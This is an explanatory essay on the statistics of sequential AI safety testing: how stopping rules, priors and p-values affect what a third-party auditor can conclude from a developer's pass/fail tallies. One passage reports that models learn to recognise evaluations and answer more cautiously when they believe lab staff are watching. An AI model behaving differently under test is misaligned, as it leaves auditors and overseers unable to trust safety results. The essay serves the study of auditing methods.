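# What a third-party auditor can conclude from sequential safety tests when stopping rules and priors differ

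## What is at issue when a developer decides when to stop testing?

An AI developer builds a model, tests it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and makes claims about its safety. An outside auditor judges whether the test results support those claims. The developer usually tests in sequence, running some tests, looking at the results and deciding whether to run more. Statisticians have studied this kind of testing since the 1940s, and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) traces the classical methods back to Abraham Wald. These methods let a tester stop early and still control the rate of wrong conclusions, but the tester must set the stopping rule beforehand. An auditor who arrives after the tests are over may not know whether the developer set one.

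Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each report 72 tests and no failures to an auditor. Alder chose to run 72 tests before it began. Birch set no number in advance, but checked its tally after every test and stopped once the record looked good. Should the auditor draw different conclusions from the two reports?

Birch's stopping rule can seem both relevant and irrelevant. Birch would have kept testing after a failure until it had enough passes to outweigh the failure, so it was going to hand over a good-looking record if it could get one. But the two models gave the same answers on the same 72 tests, and Birch's intentions did not change how its model behaved on any of them.

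### The terms

A safety claim is a statement that a model's failure rate under stated conditions is below a stated level. The failure rate is the probability that the model fails a test picked at random from those conditions. For example, a developer might count any answer that gives real help as a failure, and claim that its model fails on fewer than 2% of requests for help with breaking into computer networks.

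A stopping rule is whatever determines when the tests end, planned or not, so a release date or a budget that runs out counts as one. Alder stopped after a set number of tests. Birch decided whether to continue based on the results so far, which statisticians call optional stopping.

A party's prior is its probability for a hypothesis before it sees the results, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes's rule connects the two, and is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. (A probability of 80% makes odds of 4 to 1.) In this form the rule is

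posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. It doesn't depend on the reader's prior odds, so a ratio of 10 in favour of safety multiplies everyone's odds of safety by 10, whether they began trusting or suspicious.

The American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. In a safety test, the natural hypothesis to test is that the AI model is unsafe. The p-value is then the chance that an unsafe model would do at least as well as this one did. It is not the chance that this model is unsafe, which can't be calculated without a prior. The p-value also depends on results that never happened, because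 it includes every possible result at least as good as the observed one, and which results were possible depends on when the developer would have stopped testing.

### One per cent against five

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a model is either safe and fails 1% of tests or unsafe and fails 5%, and that no test affects the outcome of any other. A safe model then passes each test with probability 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 0.95, so each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Each failure multiplies those odds by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

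A pass is weak evidence of safety, because even the unsafe model passes 19 tests out of 20. It takes about 39 passes to offset the evidence from one failure.

A safe model gets through 72 tests without a failure with probability 0.99^72, or about 48.5%, and an unsafe model does so with probability 0.95^72, or about 2.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 19.5, so a reader who began at even odds now puts the probability of safety at 95%. But a safe model will fail at least one of the 72 tests slightly more than half the time, and its developer will then have an honest reason to want more tests.

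Suppose Birch considers the record good enough to stop as soon as it would make a reader who began at even odds at least 95% sure of safety, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19. Birch would stop at the 72nd test if there were no failures, but would need 111 passes if there were one.

The likelihood ratio is 19.5 for both developers, because 72 straight passes have the same probability under either plan. The p-values come apart. Alder's is 2.5%, the chance that an unsafe model passes all 72 tests. An unsafe model at Birch has that same 2.5% chance of a clean run, and it has other ways to a favourable report. It could fail any one of the first 72 tests, pass all the rest and stop at the 112th, which adds about 1.2%. That already makes 3.7%, before counting the routes with two or more failures. (This treats every favourable stop as an equally good result. Statisticians can rank the outcomes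 of an open-ended test in other ways and get other p-values.)

So an auditor who uses likelihood ratios will interpret the two reports the same way, but an auditor who uses p-values may not. Statisticians and philosophers still dispute which auditor is right. The difference can be larger than it is here. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as the data come in is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis.

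### Auditors and other people's tests

Third-party auditors of AI are outside organisations that check what developers claim about their models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists government bodies in Britain and the United States alongside private evaluators such as METR, which tests for dangerous autonomy, Apollo Research, which tests for covert deception, and SecureBio, which tests for help with biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), found that most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six large AI companies have voluntarily pledged to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. Auditors also have reason to rely on a developer's own tests because repeating them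 can take substantial resources. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for these experiments, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such reviews "confirmation". It accepts that full replication takes a great deal of time and computing power, and may be impossible where the tests rely on company secrets.

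### Where developer and auditor can part

An auditor can have a developer's evidence and still not accept the developer's conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on that report and on non-public material from the company, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was assessing an argument. The source of a disagreement can be identified more precisely when the evidence is a tally of passed tests. The developer and the auditor may have seen different results, or they may assume different stopping rules, start from different priors, or use different statistical models of how the tests relate to real use.

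The developer may have seen more results than it reported. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Even the outside testers OpenAI brings in before a release receive what it calls "select evaluation results". In the example, if Birch ran one more test, saw a failure and left it out, the likelihood ratio based on everything Birch knows is 3.9 instead of 19.5. With two such failures it is 0.78, so the full record slightly favours the model being unsafe. The table gives the posterior probability of safety for three readers.

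| Prior probability of safety | After 72 passes | After 72 passes and 1 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 95.1% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 68.4% | 30.2% |

Even an auditor who has every result may be wrong about why the tests ended, taking Birch for Alder or Alder for Birch. Often there is no plan on file to settle the matter. Zhou and colleagues report that people who test AI systems often put together as few as 10 to 50 cases and decide partway through which cases to try and when to finish. In the 1% against 5% example, 10 clean passes give a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and 50 give 7.9. One more test that ended in failure would cut those ratios to about 0.3 and 1.6, so the smaller suite would point towards the model being unsafe and the larger one would barely favour safety. A developer in either position will be tempted to run a few more tests. Testing may also end for reasons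 unrelated to the results. Outside testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they run into caps on how many queries they can send. An auditor can't tell from a count of 72 alone whether the tester stopped because they liked the results or because they ran out of time.

Each row of the table uses a different prior. A developer that began 80% sure and an auditor that began 10% sure can agree on every result and on the likelihood ratio of 19.5, yet finish at 98.7% and 68.4% without either making an arithmetic mistake. For this auditor to also reach 95%, the model would need 125 passes without a failure. An auditor can have decent grounds for starting low. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off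 early so that a release can go ahead on time. A developer may know things about how it trained the model that justify starting high. If it can show these to the auditor, some of the gap should close before anyone runs another test.

The statistical model is the easiest of these to overlook, because it is built into the calculation before the first test. The example allows only two failure rates, 1% and 5%. If the system being tested actually fails 2.2% of tests, a claim of "below 2%" is false. In 1,000 tests it would fail about 22, and 978 passes with 22 failures give a likelihood ratio of about 138 in favour of "safe". The results are much more probable at 1% than at 5%, but they don't show that the rate is below 2%, and an auditor who allows for rates in between will find much weaker evidence for that claim.

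The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the stated conditions. Testers who look for hard cases deliberately break that assumption, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such samples cannot be used to test a model's average performance. A pass also may not measure the intended ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which might reflect the ability to make a biological weapon or only a general grounding in microbiology.

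The problem is hardest when models behave differently under test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognize when someone is evaluating them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko 2026) describes an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when it took people for employees of AI laboratories. This does not show that a model would hide a dangerous failure rate, but it is enough for an auditor to take seriously a third hypothesis alongside "safe" and "unsafe", that the model fails 1% of tests and 5% of the time in real use.

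Under this third hypothesis, every test result is exactly as probable as it is for a safe model, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1 whether the model passes 72 tests or 72,000. An auditor who starts by giving them equal weight can never get above 50% for "safe", regardless of who chose the stopping point or how. Only evidence from outside the tests can raise that limit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need a way to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by random sampling of a model's interactions, because it gives no warning of new problems before they happen.

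## Can a developer be sure of a favourable verdict by testing until one appears?

A developer that never has to stop testing can be sure of eventually getting a favourable p-value, even for an unsafe model, but usually can't be sure of a favourable posterior probability. If the auditor has an ordinary prior and the true failure rate is one of the specific rates the auditor considers, an unsafe model has only a limited chance of ever looking safe enough to approve, and that limit is easy to calculate.

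### Checking a p-value after every test

Suppose that Birch's model is unsafe and fails exactly 5% of tests. Birch wants a significance test to reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is 5%, which is called the null hypothesis. After every test, Birch calculates the p-value as if it had always planned to stop there, and it stops once the p-value is below 5%. With no failures, that happens at the 59th test. With one failure, Birch must go on to the 93rd test, with two to the 124th, and with three to the 153rd.

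A developer that had fixed the number of tests at 59 in advance would have a 4.8% chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. Birch has the same chance at its 59th test, but if it doesn't reject the null hypothesis then, it can keep testing. The probability that it has stopped with a "significant" result rises to 7.5% by the 93rd test, 9.3% by the 124th, and 10.6% by the 153rd. Whichever of these tests it stopped at, Birch would report a p-value below 5%.

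The probability of a favourable verdict climbs towards 100% for as long as Birch keeps testing. After n tests, the model should have failed about n/20 of them. The actual count will differ from this by chance, and the typical size of the difference (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of n. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the count is about 1.64 standard deviations too low. This is unlikely at any given moment, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations grow slightly faster than the standard deviation. The count will therefore be 1.64 standard deviations too low at some point, 3 at a later point, and eventually 10.

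To see why, suppose that Birch looked at the results only after 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 tests and so on. At each look 99% of the tests are new, so the result is nearly independent of the previous one, and Birch has about a 5% chance of rejecting. After fourteen looks, Birch is more likely than not to have rejected at least once, and it can keep looking as many times as it likes.

It may have to wait absurdly long. The largest deviations grow roughly like the square root of twice the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is 2.3 standard deviations at a million tests and still only 2.5 at a billion. The average number of tests that Birch would need is in fact infinite. (If the average were finite, a theorem of Wald's would make the average squared deviation at the stopping point equal to the variance of a single test times the average number of tests. Birch only stops when the squared deviation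 is about 2.7 times as large as that.)

The statistician Herbert Robbins described the trick of testing until a favourable result appears in a 1951 lecture. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), he imagined an unscrupulous experimenter and an unwary statistician. The statistician uses a test that wrongly rejects a hypothesis only one time in a thousand, but the experimenter gets a rejection by sampling until the test produces one. Robbins added that the experimenter need not be dishonest, since experimenter and statistician are often the same person. William Feller had raised the problem in a 1940 article on extrasensory perception, where experimenters might have stopped card-guessing sessions at lucky moments, and Francis Anscombe discussed it again in 1954.

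Robbins's simplest remedy was to insist on a sample size fixed in advance. He thought this would often be too rigid, and suggested that the statistician could instead set a minimum and a maximum. An experimenter who must stop between the two can still stop when the results look favourable, but has far fewer chances to do so.

### How much a few extra looks matter

Developers run out of time and money long before a false rejection becomes certain, so the chance of one after 5 or 20 looks at the data matters more in practice. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated this chance in 1969, and Sanborn and Hills reproduce their figures in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*. The figures are for an experimenter who collects measurements in equal batches, tests after each batch whether the true average is zero, and stops at the first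 p-value below 5%. The true average is zero, so every rejection is a mistake.

| Number of looks | Chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| No limit | 100% |

Much of the increase comes early. The second look adds three percentage points, while the thirty looks from the 21st to the 50th add seven in total, because at each late look the experimenter is mostly retesting old data.

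The 1969 paper also covered results with only two possible outcomes, such as pass or fail. Statistics in Seattle's blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reran that part as a simulation, using a fair coin and checking after every toss whether it looked biased at the 5% level. The simulation wrongly rejected fairness about 6% of the time within 10 tosses, 17% within 50, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150. These rates are low for so many checks, partly because the first few tosses can't produce a significant result, however they land.

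Someone who knows how many looks there will be can correct for them. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that an experimenter who looks ten times can keep the overall error rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look. He also stressed that researchers should write the number and timing of the looks into the protocol beforehand. But in a survey cited by Sanborn and Hills, 58% of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22% to stopping early because they had found what they were looking for. Even one extra look can raise the rate of false positives by about half. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, describes simulations by Simmons and colleagues that found this increase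 when a researcher makes 20 observations in each of two groups and adds 10 more to each if the first result is not significant.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who favoured Bayesian methods, often told colleagues who used significance tests that they could cheat by stopping when the results were in their favour and pretending they had a plane to catch. The philosopher Deborah Mayo recalls how she eventually answered him in her blog post *Who is allowed to cheat?* (Error Statistics, 2013). She replied that a careful user of significance tests reports the error rate of the whole procedure, and would consider it cheating to report the p-value as if the sample size had been fixed. She asked why the lesson wasn't that Bayesians are allowed to cheat, since they make no adjustment for the stopping rule.

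### Armitage's question and Savage's answer

Armitage put much the same question to the American statistician L. J. Savage in July 1959, at a London seminar where Savage argued for Bayesian methods. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records the discussion. Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios and posteriors do not depend on the stopping rule, but he didn't see this as an advantage. He asked whether an experimenter who can always reach significance by going on long enough couldn't also push a posterior as far as they like.

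Savage said it was impossible to sample until the data justify an unjustifiable conclusion, "just as surely as it is impossible to build a perpetual-motion machine". His example was an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, hoping to convince an onlooker that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio for "mostly red" by 3, and each black ball divides it by 3. To get the ratio above 10, the person must at some point have drawn three more red balls than black, which makes it 27.

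If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever getting one ball ahead is 1/3. Getting three ahead means doing this three times, so the chance is 1/27. In the other 26 cases out of 27, the person could keep drawing forever without succeeding.

The same thing happens in the example of 1% against 5%, where Birch needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to bring an auditor from even odds to 95%. If the model is unsafe, the chance that Birch ever reaches that ratio, with no limit on the number of tests, is between 5.0% and 5.3%. Further testing soon becomes unlikely to help, because each failure lowers the ratio much more than each pass raises it. A typical run of 100 tests on an unsafe model has five failures, which leaves the ratio at about 0.016. Birch would then need 172 straight passes to reach 19, and the chance of that with an unsafe model is about 1 in 6,800.

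Birch can be sure of eventually getting a low p-value, but not a high likelihood ratio, because the p-value is calculated from the 5% failure rate alone, while the likelihood ratio compares 5% with 1%. Suppose that the model fails 460 tests out of 10,000. The p-value for a true rate of 5% is about 3%, so a significance test rejects that rate. But the observed rate of 4.6% is far closer to 5% than to 1%, and the likelihood ratio favours "unsafe" by a factor of more than 10^150. With enough tests, a result can be significant while barely differing from the null hypothesis. Birch can count on getting such a result eventually, but it won't be evidence for 1% over 5%.

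### The general bound

The urn and the safety tests are both cases of a result that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld set out in 1996. It follows from little more than the law of total probability, by which the probability of a hypothesis is found by taking each separate possible outcome, finding the probability that it occurs and the hypothesis is true, and adding these up.

Let H be the hypothesis that the model is safe and p the auditor's prior for it. Let q be the approval threshold, meaning the posterior probability of safety at which the auditor accepts the claim, and suppose that q is higher than p. Let R be the event that the posterior reaches q at some point, however long that takes. Either R happens or it doesn't, so

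P(H) = P(H and R) + P(H and not R).

The left side is p and the last term can't be negative, so P(H and R) is at most p.

Now consider all the test records on which the posterior first reaches q. There may be infinitely many, since Birch might get there at the 72nd test, the 112th or much later. On each of them the probability of H is at least q. Averaged over all of them it must also be at least q, so P(H and R) is at least q × P(R). Putting the two together,

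q × P(R) ≤ p, and therefore P(R) ≤ p/q.

This is the chance of ever reaching the threshold, whether or not the model is safe. For the chance of a mistake, take only the runs that reach q. Among these, an unsafe model is at most (1−q)/q times as probable as a safe one, so P(not H and R) is at most p(1−q)/q. Dividing by 1−p, the prior probability that the model is unsafe, gives

P(R, if the model is unsafe) ≤ p(1−q) / (q(1−p)).

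The table applies both formulas to an approval threshold of 95%.

| Prior probability of safety | Chance of ever reaching 95% | Chance if the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | at most 84.2% | at most 21.1% |
| 50% | at most 52.6% | at most 5.3% |
| 10% | at most 10.5% | at most 0.6% |

Most of the models counted in the middle column are safe, so they should reach 95%. If 500 of 1,000 models are safe and every developer keeps testing, all 500 safe models would reach 95%, and so would at most 26 of the 500 unsafe ones. About 5% of the approved models would then be unsafe, which is what a posterior of 95% should mean. *Optional stopping with Bayes Factors* (De Heide, 2021) calls this property posterior calibration and distinguishes it from two other things people mean when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. One is that the posterior is the same whatever the stopping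 rule. The other is a limit on how often a particular false hypothesis can appear well supported, as in the right-hand column.

An auditor who starts out trusting the model is much easier to mislead. If the auditor's prior that the model is safe is 80%, a likelihood ratio of 4.75 is enough to raise it to 95%, and an unsafe model has up to a 21% chance of producing one. All these chances are calculated from the auditor's own assumptions. Whether they also protect an onlooker with a different prior is a separate question.

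D. Kerridge published an earlier bound of this kind in 1963. *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie 2021) rederives it for unequal priors. The chance that the true hypothesis's posterior probability ever falls below r is at most r/(1−r) times the prior odds against that hypothesis. For an unsafe model with even prior odds and r = 5%, the bound is 1/19, the same 5.3% as before. Kerridge's own version was for several equally plausible hypotheses. With ten of them, the prior odds against the true one are 9 to 1, and the bound rises to 9/19, or 47%, because the true hypothesis starts at only 10%, already close to 5%. Ville's inequality gives a closely related limit, and statisticians use it to build tests that remain valid under any stopping rule.

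### Failure rates that the auditor left out

In 1963 Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman repeated the point for a wider audience, writing that anyone who tries to get the posterior probability of a true hypothesis down to 1% will fail 99 times in 100, "no matter how many data you, or your children after you, may collect". Sanborn and Hills accept the mathematics but think it rarely applies in psychology, because it requires one of the hypotheses to be true and that hypothesis to specify a single value rather than a range.

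Their example for the first condition is a coin. An experimenter compares the hypotheses that it lands heads 75% of the time and 25% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and each tail divides it by 3, as in Savage's urn, except that here heads and tails are equally likely. The ratio therefore follows a random walk with no overall trend, which eventually reaches every level in both directions. By tossing for long enough, the experimenter is certain to "prove" whichever hypothesis they choose.

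Safety tests have the same weakness. In the example of 1% against 5%, a model that fails about 2.5% of tests corresponds to the fair coin. Below that rate, the likelihood ratio tends to rise. So a model that fails 2.2% of tests, slightly too many for the claim "below 2%", is certain to reach a posterior of 95%. Starting from even odds, this takes about 600 tests on average, and another 800 or so raise the posterior to 99.9%. The developer doesn't need to choose when to stop, because almost any long run of tests will favour safety. The bound does not apply here, because the auditor gave the true failure rate zero probability.

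Suppose that an auditor considers every failure rate from 0% to 10% equally likely and wants to know whether a model's rate is below 2%. The prior probability of that claim is 20%. By the bound, if the rate is above 2%, the chance that the claim's posterior probability ever reaches 95% is at most 1.3%, but that is an average over all rates from 2% to 10%. At a rate of exactly 2%, the chance is 100%. This is because, with a smooth prior and many tests, the posterior for "below 2%" is close to one minus the p-value for a rate of 2%, so the law of the iterated logarithm applies to it as well. For rates just above 2%, the chance is nearly as high.

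Savage had made the same point to Armitage, whose own example was about whether an unknown average is positive. Savage conceded that if the average is only very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince people that it is positive. He didn't think this mattered, because someone with a smooth prior is very sure from the start that the average is not that close to zero. The mistake may also do little harm in a safety audit, since an auditor who approves a model at 2.001% in the belief that it is below 2% has probably not put anyone in much more danger.

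Another participant, David Cox, objected that if the question is whether the data are consistent with a particular value, a prior that makes nearby values very improbable has partly prejudged the issue. Good suggested a prior that rises to a sharp peak at the value in question. The auditor could similarly put, say, 20% on a failure rate of exactly 2%, another 20% on lower rates and the rest on higher ones. The chance that a model at exactly 2% ever reaches 95% then drops from certainty to at most 5.3%. But the auditor must claim that one exact failure rate is especially plausible, which is hard to defend without some reason to expect it.

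### Dubins's example

The proof of the bound averaged over infinitely many possible records, and it also assumed that if the posterior is at least q on every one of them, it is at least q overall. This requires countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Most mathematicians treat it as an axiom. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, did not think that rationality required it, and Savage's 1954 axioms require only finite additivity, the same rule for finite lists.

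Probabilities that are merely finitely additive obey the addition rule for finite lists of mutually exclusive events but break it for some infinite lists. The mathematician Lester Dubins used them to construct an example in which a single observation leads to a foregone conclusion. In his example, a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 0.5, and the observation is a positive whole number, N. If H is true, N is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If H is false, N is equally likely to be any positive whole number.

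No countably additive distribution can give every whole number the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the total would be infinite, and if it were zero, the total would be zero. A distribution that is only finitely additive can give each number probability zero and still make it certain that one of them will come up.

Suppose that N turns out to be 7. Its probability was 1/128 if H is true and zero if H is false. By Bayes's rule, the posterior probability of H is

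(0.5 × 1/128) / (0.5 × 1/128 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The same calculation works for 8, a billion or any other number, so the probability of H always goes from 0.5 to 1. Under the bound, the chance of reaching a posterior of 1 from a prior of 0.5 should be at most 50%, but here it is 100%, even if H is false.

Putting a limit on N helps show what has gone wrong. Suppose that if H is false, N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Then only the numbers from 1 to 9 count as evidence for H, and the chance of getting one of them if H is false is just 0.9%. Any larger number counts against H. If the limit is a million, the numbers from 1 to 19 count as evidence for H, but the chance of getting one if H is false is only 0.0019%. Raising the limit increases how many numbers would be misleading if H is false, but makes getting one less likely. With no limit, every number counts as evidence for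 H, so no result could count against it.

### Improper priors

This matters in practice because statisticians often use priors that behave in a similar way. An improper prior is a set of weights whose total is infinite, such as the flat prior, which puts equal weight on every number from minus infinity to plus infinity. Statisticians use improper priors to express ignorance, and these priors often give sensible answers because multiplying by the likelihood can make the total finite. One way to interpret the flat prior as a real probability is to make it merely finitely additive, with probability zero for every bounded range.

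Suppose a scientist gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that some quantity is exactly zero, and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over all numbers. A measurement with a standard deviation of 1 comes out at 5, which would ordinarily be strong evidence against zero. But under the evenly spread alternative, the probability of a reading anywhere near 5 is zero, as it was for every whole number in Dubins's example. The scientist therefore becomes certain that the quantity is zero, and would have done so after any other reading.

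Cutting the flat prior off at some large number makes it proper, but the answer then depends on the number chosen. After the reading of 5, the scientist is 75% sure that the quantity is zero if the limits are plus and minus a million, and 99.97% sure if they are plus and minus a billion.

A failure rate has to be between 0 and 1, so equal weight on every possible rate is an ordinary prior and causes no such trouble. But a well-known improper prior for rates, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, weights each rate f in proportion to 1/(f(1−f)). The total weight is infinite near 0 and near 1. After a single pass, the total near 1 becomes finite, but the total near 0 stays infinite. An auditor who took this literally would then be certain that the model fails less than once in a billion tests. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing the first test and getting this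 verdict. The verdict is not a foregone conclusion in Dubins's sense, because a failure on the first test would have made the auditor just as certain that the model almost always fails.

### Paying not to look

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also pointed out the strange consequence that someone with the beliefs in Dubins's example may pay to avoid free information. Suppose a friend offers this person a bet that pays $3 if H is false and costs $1 if H is true. At even odds, the bet is worth $1 to them on average. The friend also offers to reveal N first, for free. But the person already knows that any value of N will make them sure of H, and that they will then turn the bet down. Seeing N would make them give up a bet they now value at $1, so it is worth paying up to $1 to keep N hidden.

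If they accept the bet and then see N, they will be certain of losing $1 and will pay 90 cents to cancel it. They lose 90 cents whatever N is and whether or not H is true, and they could have predicted this in advance. With countable additivity and ordinary updating, free evidence never has a negative expected value for a single decision-maker whose choices don't affect what others do.

One way out is to commit to a decision before seeing N. At that point, the plan "take the bet whatever N turns out to be" is worth $1 on average, and someone who could stick to it would lose nothing by learning N. But they would be acting against their own posterior every time. An auditor who did this could no longer use a posterior of 95% as the approval threshold.

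Another proposal, from Backe in 1999, is that Bayesians should refuse to run experiments that can only come out one way. Fletcher objects that this doesn't help someone who has to interpret a finished experiment, and it would be naive to assume that the experimenter followed the advice. An auditor who receives a developer's finished tests is in this position.

The remaining option is to require countable additivity. This restores the bound and rules out Dubins's example. It also rules out spreading probability evenly over an infinite range, so many of the standard priors for ignorance can no longer be taken literally. De Finetti's objection remains, because his argument that rational people avoid bets they are sure to lose covers only finite collections of bets. The restriction to proper priors matters little to an auditor if the claim is about a failure rate, because many proper priors are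 available between 0 and 1. It matters more for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as how many hours a system will run before its first serious failure. For these, the auditor has to choose a proper prior and justify how much probability it gives to very large values.

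## Is an auditor with a different prior protected too?

An auditor with a different prior is only partly protected. The p/q bound limits how often a developer can convince an auditor, but it uses the auditor's own prior. In practice, a developer may use its own prior, stop testing when its posterior is high enough, and report the result. An auditor who accepts the developer's statistical model can still be sure that the result was not guaranteed in advance. But if the statistical model leaves out the true failure rate, a system that fails at twice the claimed rate can be certain to pass.

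### Watching someone else's experiment

In *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) considered an onlooker who watches an experimenter collect data until the posterior probability of some hypothesis reaches a chosen level. The two share a statistical model, so they agree on how probable any set of results is for each possible value of the unknown quantity, but they disagree about how probable those values were before seeing any data. The measurements are independent and normally distributed. The experimenter's prior is conjugate, which means that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. The onlooker can have any countably additive prior.

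Suppose that Birch scores each of its model's answers for harmfulness. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown average, and Birch claims that this average is zero or below. Its prior for the average is also a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero, so Birch starts out 50% sure of its claim. After n tests with a total score of S, its posterior is a bell curve centred on S/(n+1) with a standard deviation of 1/√(n+1). The probability of the claim reaches 95% when

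S ≤ −1.645 × √(n+1).

If the true average is −0.1, the claim is true. The total falls by 0.1 per test on average, while the line it has to cross falls only with the square root of n. The expected total crosses the line at about the 270th test, and Birch is certain to stop eventually. If the true average is +0.1, the total tends to rise, away from the line. A run of low scores might take the total across early on, but the longer it goes without crossing, the less likely it is to cross at all. More generally, Birch is certain to stop if and only if the true average is zero or below. Kadane and colleagues gave conditions under which no experiment is certain to leave a hypothesis less probable than it was at the start, and used an example with normal data to extend this result to an onlooker.

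The onlooker doesn't know the true average, so to find the probability that Birch will ever stop, they weight the chance of stopping at each possible average by their own prior and add up the results. This probability is below 100% for anyone who gives some probability to averages above zero, however much they disagree with Birch about the rest. Learning only that Birch has reached 95% is evidence for the claim, because Birch was certain to reach it if the claim was true, but not if it was false.

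Birch's passing result may be very weak evidence of safety. As Savage conceded to Armitage, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed if the true average is only just on the wrong side of zero. If the average is exactly zero, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that Birch is certain to stop eventually, so there is some number of tests within which it has a 99% chance of stopping. If the average is a tiny positive number instead, the chance of stopping within that many tests is still close to 99%. The same argument works for 99.9%. A developer with unlimited tests can therefore almost always get a barely unsafe model past its own threshold.

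The model has to be very close to the boundary for Birch to be likely to stop. With a threshold of 95%, moving the true average ten times closer to zero cuts the chance that Birch never stops by only about a third. Raising the chance of stopping from 50% to 90% would require an average roughly ten thousand times closer to zero.

The boundary also explains why the onlooker's prior must be countably additive. An onlooker whose prior is only finitely additive can be certain that the average is above zero and also certain, for each positive number, however small, that the average is below it. This onlooker would be sure both that Birch's claim is false and that Birch will reach 95% for it.

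### Two possible failure rates

The auditor has a stronger guarantee in a pass/fail test with only two possible failure rates. If a safe model fails 1% of tests and an unsafe one fails 5%, the unsafe model has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of 1%. This bound holds whatever anyone's prior, because it is calculated assuming that the failure rate is 5%.

The guarantee applies to the likelihood ratio, not to the posterior the developer announces. A developer that begins 94% sure of safety needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.21 to reach 95%, which takes five passes in a row. An unsafe model passes its first five tests 77% of the time, and with unlimited testing the developer has about an 80% chance of reaching 95% on such a model. An auditor who began at even odds would be 55% sure after the same five passes. So an auditor who hears "we are now 95% sure"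 should ask how sure the developer was before the tests.

### Failure rates in between

The guarantee lapses if the model fails at some rate other than 1% or 5%. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by 0.0412 with each pass and falls by 1.609 with each failure. If the true failure rate is f, the average change per test is

0.0412 × (1−f) − 1.609 × f,

which is zero when f is about 2.5%. At or below that rate, as with the fair coin, a developer that tests for long enough is certain to reach any likelihood ratio it likes.

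Above 2.5% the developer may never succeed, and its chance depends on how far above. To calculate it, find the power h for which the likelihood ratio raised to h stays the same on average from one test to the next:

(1−f) × (0.99/0.95)^h + f × 0.2^h = 1.

The likelihood ratio raised to the power h then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching $10. Likewise, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19^h, and here it is just under that limit. If the failure rate is 5%, h is 1 and the chance is at most 1 in 19, but if the failure rate is 3%, h is 0.235 and the chance is about 50%.

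| True failure rate | Chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 19 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 15% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 2.6% | 86% |
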